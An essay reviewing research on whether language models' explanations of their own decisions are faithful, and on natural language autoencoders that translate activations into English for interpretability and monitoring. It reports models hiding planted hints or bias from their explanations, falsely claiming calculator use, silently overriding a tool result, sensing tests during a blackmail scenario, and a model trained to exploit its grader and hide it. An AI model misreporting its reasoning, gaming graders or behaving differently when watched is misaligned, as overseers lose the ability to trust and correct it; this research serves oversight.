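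A self-explanation can also be useful as an argument. The claim that Ruth's debts exceed 40% of her income is worth checking, whether or not it influenced the model's decision. Sarkar recommends presenting self-explanations as arguments, with a warning that the model cannot explain its own behaviour. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, also favour this approach, but insist that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

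### Planted hints

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons for an answer, so researchers often introduce a known one. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes how they insert a cue that changes the model's answer, then check whether the model describes the cue's influence. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 with cues such as a suggested answer, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them.

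*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) uses a different check. A model that has turned down a job applicant edits the CV until, by its own account, it would recommend them. The researchers then give the edited CV to the same model in a fresh session and see whether its recommendation changes. The results varied by model, type of explanation and task.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 newer reasoning models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using written hints that pointed to wrong answers. In 10,276 runs, a model switched to the hinted answer. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each of these runs' reasoning traces depended on the hint, and it found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with little relation to model size. A second method searched for keywords first and sent only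 the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint was | Runs where the answer switched | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
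| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged that models acknowledged social pressure least and rule-breaking most. The two methods give very different results for the professor, probably because the keyword search counts any mention. It seems that traces nearly always mentioned the professor but often gave other reasons for the answer. Whether that counts as an admission depends on what we want from an explanation.

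Chance may also explain part of the low score for earlier answers, because when a model switches to the suggested answer by chance, there is no influence for its trace to mention. Each hint appeared in 5,976 runs. If models switched by chance in 3% of those, that would account for about 180 of the 650 switches in the first row but only a small part of the 3,232 in the last.

Young also compared traces with final answers. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress these mentions. But the prompt asked them only to select one answer, so some may have left out the hint for brevity. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually wouldn't learn of the hint.

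### Influences already in the question

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from ordinary facts. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead changed details already in a question. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender. In one, it said it favoured the younger candidate for her problem-solving skills, and in another, the older candidate for her experience.

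To measure this, Matton and colleagues gave each concept in a question, such as the candidates' ages, two scores:

- The causal effect is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes. It is the average, over alternative values, of *D*(answers after the change, original answers), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
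- The implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence.

Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across the concepts in a question. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effect, and negative if they tend to cite concepts with less effect more often.

On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with wide, overlapping margins of error. One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which was generally incompetent. All three models almost always replied that they couldn't tell, and the two GPT models said this was because the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. The question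 was no less ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have helped cause the refusal. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the explanations did not mention.

The same three models scored lower on 30 medical questions, between 0.30 and 0.50. One question was about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing fluids and food. Her mental state on arrival influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers most, with an effect of 0.32, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

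Arcuschin and colleagues, whose loan study found that models rarely cited religion when it flipped their decisions, also tested hiring. Several models were about 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to interview women, or applicants with names associated with Black Americans, and usually didn't cite gender or race as a reason. In other cases, models often did cite such factors. Across the hiring, loan and university admissions tasks, the researchers reported no hidden bias for many combinations of model and factor, in 83% of them because the model had cited the factor too often for it to count as hidden.

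These studies look for causes that are missing from an explanation. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked whether the reason a model does give is the right one. Their models chose, for example, between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and then named the attribute that mattered most. From each model's choices on 400 problems, the researchers estimated how much weight it gave each attribute:

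log-odds of choosing drug A = *b*₀ + the sum, over attributes, of *b* × *d*,

where *d* is how many levels better A is on that attribute, *b* is the attribute's weight and *b*₀ allows for a general preference for whichever option is labelled A. The attribute with the largest *b* × *d* in favour of the predicted choice counts as the real driver.

On new problems, these weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute a model named matched the inferred driver of its choice only 61% of the time. At most three attributes can favour the chosen option, so guessing at random among those would match at least a third of the time.

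Some of the mismatches may come from the test rather than the models. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.2 and safety a weight of 0.8, and drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Safety contributes 1.6 and efficacy 1.2, so a model that names efficacy is marked wrong, even though both mattered. The estimated weights also mispredict a fifth of the choices, so the test may sometimes misidentify the main factor. Still, the models' choices were clearly more consistent than their descriptions of those choices.

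### Reasoning traces as working notes

Levy and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace can help produce an answer without explaining it. They compare the model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write whatever helped them continue, such as partial results or private abbreviations, and would leave most of their thinking unwritten.

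Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, as a mathematical example. A program that calculates each number from the earlier ones needs all of them to reach 42, but the list does not show how it calculated any of them. The program could also add 10 to each number before storing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. The stored list would then begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and a reader who took it literally would get the wrong values. Levy and colleagues infer that a model might use a phrase like "I need to reconsider this approach" to represent something other than what a reader takes it to mean.

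The example shows that a useful trace can be incomplete or misleading, but not how often this happens. The Anthropic researchers found both accurate and misleading traces in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model calculating the root, as it had described in its trace. On another, the model had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. When the user said they had got 4, the graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and then presenting 0.8 as the cosine. Changing the user's figure changed the trace to match. Without a figure from the user, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none.

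Tracing a long piece of reasoning this way takes a lot of computing. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, trace only a few informative words in each sentence and measure how far the resulting graphs differ from the written reasoning. Their detector outperformed earlier ones on four datasets. But the datasets' labels come from visible signs of unfaithfulness rather than a known record of the computation, so the result shows only that the detector agrees with those signs.

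### How much self-explanations help with prediction

Counting omissions is a poor measure of whether an explanation is useful overall, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much self-explanations help an observer predict a model's behaviour. They also argue that tests based on planted hints become less informative as models improve, because better models are misled by fewer hints.

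First, a model answers a question and explains its answer, for example about whether a patient has heart disease. An observer then predicts the model's answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

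If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33, which means it reduces the observer's errors by a third. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets about health, business and ethics. Most of the paired cases came from real records and differed in at most two details, which avoids the strange inputs that artificial edits can produce. Five other language models acted as observers. The researchers varied whether a model answered or explained first, so some explanations could have influenced the answer.

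Explanations from all 18 models raised prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 36.5%). The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes questions but only 6% on moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations did not help or made predictions worse.

No explanation could have scored 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. But this randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, while the model's explanations scored 35.6%.

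All five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation in 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these errors may be due to chance variation in the model's answers, since each model answered each question only once.

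In one such case, a version of the trolley problem, GPT-5.2 decides what a car about to hit pedestrians should do. The car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women. By its stated principle, the model should have continued again, but it chose to swerve and kill the men.

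The model chose to save the women both times, which its explanation had given no reason to expect. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, so it is less likely that the answer changed at random, though the researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem.

### Self-knowledge or a good guess

An explanation could help an observer even if the model has no insight into itself. If a model diagnoses heart disease, almost any sensible explanation will mention chest pain, which probably did affect the answer. Mayne and colleagues tested this much as Nisbett and Wilson did with people, replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

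Self-explanations were slightly better than explanations from other models in all five model families. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. For Gemma 3, the gains were 35.0% and 33.2%. Across the five families, other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain from self-explanations, so observers could have learned most of the same information from another model.

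Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Access to a reasoning trace cannot fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma models do not write one. But it might come from a model's general habits of judgement. A model that usually gives age a lot of weight may both decide by age and mention age in its explanation, without any access to how it made that particular decision. The other models had matched its answer in only one case and might weigh age differently. A stricter test would use explanations from a model that agrees with the first on many related cases. If the advantage then disappeared, shared habits of judgement would be enough to explain it.

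In *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath tested whether an explanation contains enough information to determine the answer. They asked a model to write other inputs that fit its explanation, then checked whether it gave those inputs the same answer. If "debts above 40% of income" were sufficient, the bank's model would decline every application it wrote to fit that description. The explanations were insufficient, even though the models had written the test cases themselves. Larger or more capable models did no better.

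They also prove that unless an explanation completely determines the answer, it can be sufficient for one population and insufficient for another. The bank's explanation to Ruth could likewise be sufficient for applicants in her postcode but not for those across town.

Models seem to have some knowledge of their own states. Freedman and Toni cite evidence that models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be correct. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations tended to help more when it expressed more confidence, and they cite studies in which further training taught models to report internal information more accurately. Models may therefore have a limited ability to introspect that training can improve.

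### Whether the errors flatter the model

Several of the best-known errors flatter the model. Claude's account of adding by carrying the one makes it look methodical, GPT-5.2's principle makes it look impartial, and GPT-3.5's comments about skills and experience make it look like a fair employer. But researchers choose striking examples, and an explanation that hid an admirable motive would attract less attention. To know whether errors usually flatter the model, we also need to count those that make it look worse.

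Young's results do not fit the idea that models simply prefer explanations that make them look good. Using an answer key obtained without authorisation looks worse than deferring to a professor, yet models acknowledged the answer key much more often, as judged by Claude. The medical case does not fit either, because considering a patient's mental state does not make a doctor look bad.

Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Leaving out the helpful hints flatters the model, because it appears to have solved the puzzles alone. However, a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning, which gives the model a reason to mention it, while a helpful hint may simply agree with that reasoning.

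Mayne and colleagues looked for flattery more systematically. For each detail in a question, they calculated

relative risk = (rate of highly misleading explanations when the detail changes) / (rate when it stays the same).

The relative risk for a detail such as education is the share of explanations that are highly misleading when that detail changes, divided by the share when it doesn't, so 9% and 6% would give 1.5. When models predicted people's incomes from 1994 census data, the relative risk was about 1 for sex, race and age, so changing these details made no difference to how often explanations were highly misleading. It was about 1.3 for occupation, and for education Mayne and colleagues' paper gives 1.4 in one place and 1.6 in another. On questions about breast cancer, the highest relative risk was 1.83, for radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most errors come from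 the difficulty of describing how the model uses relevant facts, rather than from hiding social bias.

Matton and colleagues' finding that GPT models left social identity out of their explanations seems to contradict this, but that study used older models and questions that invite stereotypes, such as which of two men is incompetent. There is less reason for an explanation to omit sex or race when the task is predicting 1994 incomes, since both were correlated with income and the question lists them as evidence. On moral dilemmas, where a preference for one sex would be more embarrassing, Mayne's team also found the least helpful explanations and a slightly raised relative risk, about 1.1, for social values.

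Relative risk can also miss concealment. Suppose sex affects only 1 in 100 of a model's income predictions, and the model's explanations never mention it. Changing the sex would rarely change the prediction, so observers would rarely be wrong and the relative risk would stay near 1. A fair comparison would measure how often the model mentioned sex in cases where sex changed the answer, and how often it mentioned education in cases where education did.

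Models tend to give the reasons expected of a competent person, such as carrying the one, citing vital signs or comparing experience. The evidence so far fits this pattern better than it fits flattery, though these reasons are usually respectable, so the explanation often flatters the model as a side effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest a related cause, which is that models tend to agree with people and so offer explanations that match people's expectations.

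To test whether models' explanations of their own decisions flatter them, researchers could collect explanations that experiments have shown to be wrong. Judges would see the stated reason and the real one, without knowing which was which, and pick the one that made the decision-maker look better. If they picked the stated reason in 300 of 400 cases, the explanations would tend to flatter. The judges could then repeat the test with other models' explanations of the same decisions. Equally flattering results would point to shared expectations about good reasons, while more flattery in the models' explanations of their own decisions would suggest that models favour themselves.

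### Separating concealment from difficulty

When a model leaves an unflattering cause out of its explanation, it may be hiding the cause or may be unable to put it into words. Arcuschin and colleagues leave this question open for the biases they found. To separate the two possibilities, researchers could train four copies of a loan model, each to rely on a different factor, and ask each copy to explain its decisions. The factors would vary in how embarrassing they are and how hard they are to describe, but would have the same effect on decisions.

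| What the copy relies on | If models conceal | If models struggle to describe it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's religion | Rarely mentions it | Usually mentions it |
| The applicant's nearest branch | Usually mentions it | Usually mentions it |
| A complicated mix of religion, age and income | Rarely mentions religion | Rarely describes the mix |
| A complicated mix of branch, age and income | Usually mentions the branch | Rarely describes the mix |

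The first row is the most informative because a single factor is easy to name. If the first copy rarely mentioned religion while the second usually mentioned the branch, the difficulty of naming a factor could not explain the difference.

Imitation could still explain why the model leaves out religion. People seldom write that they turned someone down because of religion, so a model that learned from their explanations may seldom write it either, without any aim of hiding it. Researchers could tell the model that the bank permits the use of religion and wants a full list of factors. If the model then named religion, it must have been able to do so all along. Researchers would need to give the same instruction to a copy that doesn't use religion, in case the model names whatever the prompt suggests.

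In some of Young's reasoning traces, the model names a hint that it leaves out of its final answer. Since the model was able to put the hint into words, it must have left it out for another reason, such as brevity or concealment. Asking for a complete explanation in the final answer would help to distinguish between those two.

When neither the trace nor the answer mentions a factor, researchers have to look inside the model. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model's activations contain information about whether its explanation is sufficient, so researchers may be able to recover some of what the text omits. If the religion features were active and affected the wording while the model wrote an explanation that left religion out, that would be evidence that the model was concealing religion's influence or had learned not to mention it, rather than that it had no access to it. It would not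 show that the model meant to deceive anyone.

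## Translating a model's internal states into English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates a model's activations into English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who published the method in May 2026, built NLAs for three Claude models and several open ones. An NLA's text comes from the model's activations, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. But a second language model writes that text, and its training doesn't reward it for writing true statements.

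### How the method works

An NLA consists of two models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into English, and the reconstructor turns the English back into an activation. For one activation *h*, the process is:

1. Researchers run the original model on a text and record *h* at one word position and one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.
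2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe *h*. The prompt contains *h* itself, in a place where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads those passages without seeing *h* and computes a guess, *ĥ*.

Plain copies of the model are bad at this. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never encountered an activation in place of a word. To give the training a warm start, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe, in about 150 to 200 words, what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a text snippet. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about the model's internal state. The researchers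 acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

After the warm start, the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. Its reward is

−‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

the negative of the squared distance between the real activation and the guess. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to make better guesses from the verbalizer's text.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved, which was another reason to introduce one. During reinforcement learning, the researchers also apply a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it made after the warm start. The penalty keeps the text in ordinary English but doesn't check whether its claims are true.

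The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The Claude NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after training. An FVE of 0.7 means that the text preserves 70% of the variation in the numbers, not that 70% of its claims are true.

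### What the translations got right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the "rabbit" translation of Claude Opus 4.6's activation by editing it. In the verbalizer's text for the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into activations, and the researchers added the difference between the two to the model's own activation at the line break. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference, the model stopped ending the couplet on "rabbit". The edit succeeded in about half of attempts, and the new rhyme was "mouse" about as often as "house".

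In the second case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the NLA texts mentioned the language of the coming answer well before the model wrote anything in it, and they rarely mentioned other foreign languages. They suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

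In the third case, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA texts, the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends with 91" active on the original problem and outweighing an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

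The NLA texts in the third case also referred to deception at the point where the model gave its answer. The graph doesn't confirm these references, since the features it traced were about digits. Because the references didn't appear at earlier tokens, the researchers took them to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

### Invented details

The same NLA texts also contained made-up content, which researchers call confabulation. One text for the rabbit couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

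Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each of its claims with the document. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the passage. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend looking for repeated themes rather than relying on single statements.

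The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the reward should favour true claims. But the difference was an average over many texts and was too noisy to identify which claims in a particular text were false.

### Claims about what a model is thinking

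A reader can check claims about the input against the input itself, but has no such record for checking claims about the model's thinking. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. The NLA text included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", but a reader can't confirm or refute from the transcript that Claude had this thought.

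The suspicion might also have come from the verbalizer. It is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. If an activation represented only blackmail, an engineer and a shutdown, a verbalizer that had learned to associate such stories with safety tests could add the suspicion that this was a test.

The researchers therefore looked for indirect evidence. They translated activations at 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 texts referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and under 1% on ordinary conversations. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic, the rate fell or stayed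 the same on every test, though some of the differences could be due to chance. The rate also rose when they strengthened an internal pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they weakened it.

These results are good evidence that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that represented only how artificial a prompt looks could produce the same results. For example, one rewrite turned a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment, which removed both a reason to suspect a test and the exam format.

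### Identifying a state and describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld's wider argument, from October 2026, concerns the reward itself:

1. An NLA's text counts as successful if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.
2. To make that possible, the text has to identify the activation, but it doesn't have to describe correctly what the activation does in the model.
3. A text with a false description can therefore score as well as a text with a true one.
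4. So a good score does not establish that the description is true.

Their main example is an explanation with two clauses. The first links a state to apologetic words such as "unfortunately", and the second describes that state as the model's decision to soften bad news. In the simplest case, the reconstructor can identify the state from the first clause alone, and the text scores, say, 0.70. Deleting the second clause leaves the score at 0.70, and so does replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, if the reconstructor doesn't use that clause either.

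Suppressing the state could distinguish between these explanations. If the state softens bad news, the model's rejection letters should become blunter. If it estimates social class, the way the model adapts to different readers should change. Neither prediction follows from the version with only the first clause.

In practice, the second clause would probably change the reconstruction a little. "Social class" might move it away from the real activation and lower the score. Šekrst and Geld reply that the score would then fall because the text is far from the activation, not because it is false. A false clause with closer wording, such as "the model deciding to deliver bad news bluntly", might not lower the score at all. They interpret the deletion experiment in the same way. Deleting false claims unrelated to the passage did less damage than deleting related false ones, as we would expect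 if the score depends on closeness.

The argument shows that the score cannot guarantee a true description, but it leaves open whether the descriptions are usually false and whether the score is useful as evidence. If true descriptions of a state's role tend to be closer to the activation than false ones, a high score would be weak evidence that a description is true. The deletion experiment can't settle this, because every claim in it was about the input text.

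### Replies to the argument

The edits that changed Claude's behaviour are the most direct reply. If changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changes the rhyme, the word seems to describe something the model uses. Šekrst and Geld accept this but say the evidence comes from the intervention, since the reconstruction score would have been just as high without it. They are right, but the example also shows that researchers can test an NLA's descriptions.

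The mouse edit tests only part of the description. The researchers changed every word connected with the rabbit at once, so the result doesn't support the description's other claims, such as the one about a humorous punchline. Adding a "mouse" pattern might also make a model write "mouse" even if the original translation was wrong.

A second edit avoids this last problem. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA texts and added the resulting difference to the model's activation. This made odd answers more common and had a larger effect than a random change did. Because the edit didn't mention odd numbers, this is better evidence that the state affected the choice. The state could still represent the instructions rather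 than a belief about them. The original behaviour was also fragile and did not seem to recur when the researchers used Anthropic's public service.

Another reply is that researchers check NLA texts by other methods. This works well when other methods exist. The language bug, for example, could be checked against the training data that caused it. For test awareness, the checks are evidence that a state exists, but not that the verbalizer describes it correctly. If a deployed model has a hidden goal, there may be no independent record of that goal.

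The most modest reply is that NLAs are only a source of hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this use and tested it on a model from an earlier study, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that an AI auditor without access to the training data discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. The auditor still failed most of the time, but an NLA can be useful for finding leads even if many of them are wrong.

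Šekrst and Geld object that this advice is "sound exactly where it is least needed", because researchers can check hypotheses about ordinary bugs but may have no way to check those about strategic deception. This seems too pessimistic, since researchers can still use a description of a hidden state to predict behaviour. If Claude declined to blackmail the engineer only because it suspected a test, weakening that suspicion should make blackmail more common. But the description has to be specific enough that the prediction could turn out wrong, and a general theme such as "evaluation" often isn't.

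Šekrst and Geld's proposals would make such tests routine. Researchers would separate the words that identify a state from the claims about what that state does, and would label those claims as hypotheses until an intervention had tested them. They would also report how often the verbalizer makes false claims about the input, as a warning about the claims that nobody can check. This rate is only a rough guide, since the verbalizer may be more or less accurate about the model's thinking than about the input text.

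### Experiments on identifying and describing

Several experiments show that NLAs can identify what an activation contains. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that added a concept to the activations for a neutral text. The NLA named the concept 46% of the time when it was present and never when it was absent.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, added and subtracted activations. For example, they subtracted the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and added the one for "woman". If the verbalizer responds to the combined activation, its text should mention "queen". Across four open models and a large set of such analogies, the texts contained the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

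NLA texts can contain information that the original model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group or native language, or when a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA translations of its own activations than when it read the original text.

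*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can certify what a reader learns from the text. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "happy" and "sad" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing the internal state. The reconstructions and their scores stay the same, but a person who reads the text now believes the opposite of what the unswapped text would have told them.

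Denamganaï also tested how much automatic readers can learn from real NLAs for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each reader received an NLA text and tried to pick the true account of a conversation from among false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. The score is the share of the possible improvement over a baseline in which the reader received the wrong evidence, so 0% means the reader did no better than the baseline and 100% means it always chose correctly.

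The NLA texts were much more useful for identifying a conversation than for telling which detailed account of it was true. When asked to pick the true account, a language model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma using the NLA text, and 92% to 100% using the conversation itself. When the task was to identify which conversation an NLA text came from, readers scored 58% to 74% for Qwen.

Those accounts were about the conversation, so a reader with the transcript wouldn't need an NLA. Denamganaï also tested whether readers could learn something about the model's processing: whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in both models' activations, but the NLA texts never mentioned the hint, and readers could infer little about its influence from them.

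*Would this change your answer?* (2026) covered a wider range of behaviours. Its researchers edited prompts and measured how often a model's behaviour changed. In one experiment, they renamed a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" to see whether the model would still misstate the function's range. A claim that an edit mattered counted as true if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed by 15 or less. According to Bazzani and Mossing, NLAs did not improve predictions of which edits would matter, compared with reading the transcript alone.

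Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what would have happened with a different prompt. If so, an NLA could translate an activation perfectly and still not explain the model's behaviour. This can't fully explain the result of Denamganaï's experiment, because the classifier found information that the NLA texts left out.

### Single claims and private codes

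In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026), Dingeto tested whether reconstruction depends on the specific claims in an NLA text. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 claims from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with a false alternative and measured the effect on reconstruction. Only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference, though the figure ranged from 1.6% to 4.2% depending on how large an effect had to be to count.

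The other 98% of the claims were not necessarily false, because a true claim may have no effect if the rest of the text already conveys the same information. The test is also insensitive, and Dingeto treats 2% as a lower bound. In a related check, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims as often, the true figure would be about 7%, which is still low.

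Reconstruction still worked when Dingeto paraphrased the texts but got much worse when their content words were missing, so it seems to depend more on the general subject than on specific facts. A simple classifier trained on the activations also recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject, although the model's own output layer could still use those facts to predict the next word. The difficulty of recovering specific facts may help explain the invented details, because the warm start trains the verbalizer to write specific examples whether or not it can recover them from the activation.

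The warm start can have a lasting effect. Denamganaï describes an experiment, also posted on the Alignment Forum, in which researchers started an NLA on implausible summaries, such as a false account of what a text is about. After reinforcement learning improved its reconstruction, the NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normally trained one, but most of its claims were still implausible, and about ten times fewer were plausible than in the normal NLA. The result comes from one small model and may not hold for the Claude NLAs, but it shows that NLAs with similar reconstruction scores can produce very different texts.

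A verbalizer and reconstructor can also develop a private code, in which a false word carries information that only that reconstructor can decode. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories in which every fact was known. Such codes appeared in all five standard runs. An independent reconstructor given the same texts could still use the true words but got little information from the false ones.

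The evidence from larger models is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the Claude NLAs' texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. These changes would probably have broken a code that depended on exact wording. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in the Gemma NLA but not in the Qwen one, and both did badly on the line-ups. Private codes are therefore a risk, but they don't explain most of the failures so far.

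### Training for fewer false claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the standard training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026). The rate of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved, unlike in the Claude NLAs. In one example, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA text gave three different names, all wrong.

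Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The statement "It points east or west" may be true and rule out half the possibilities, but it doesn't improve a reconstructor's single best guess, because the average of east and west is the centre, the same as the average of all four directions. The verbalizer therefore receives no reward for this partial information.

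Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and asks the reconstructor to remove it with the help of the text. If the noisy version lies between north and east, "east or west" shows that the original was east. The verbalizer now earns a reward for the same partial information. The table shows the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support:

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
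|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
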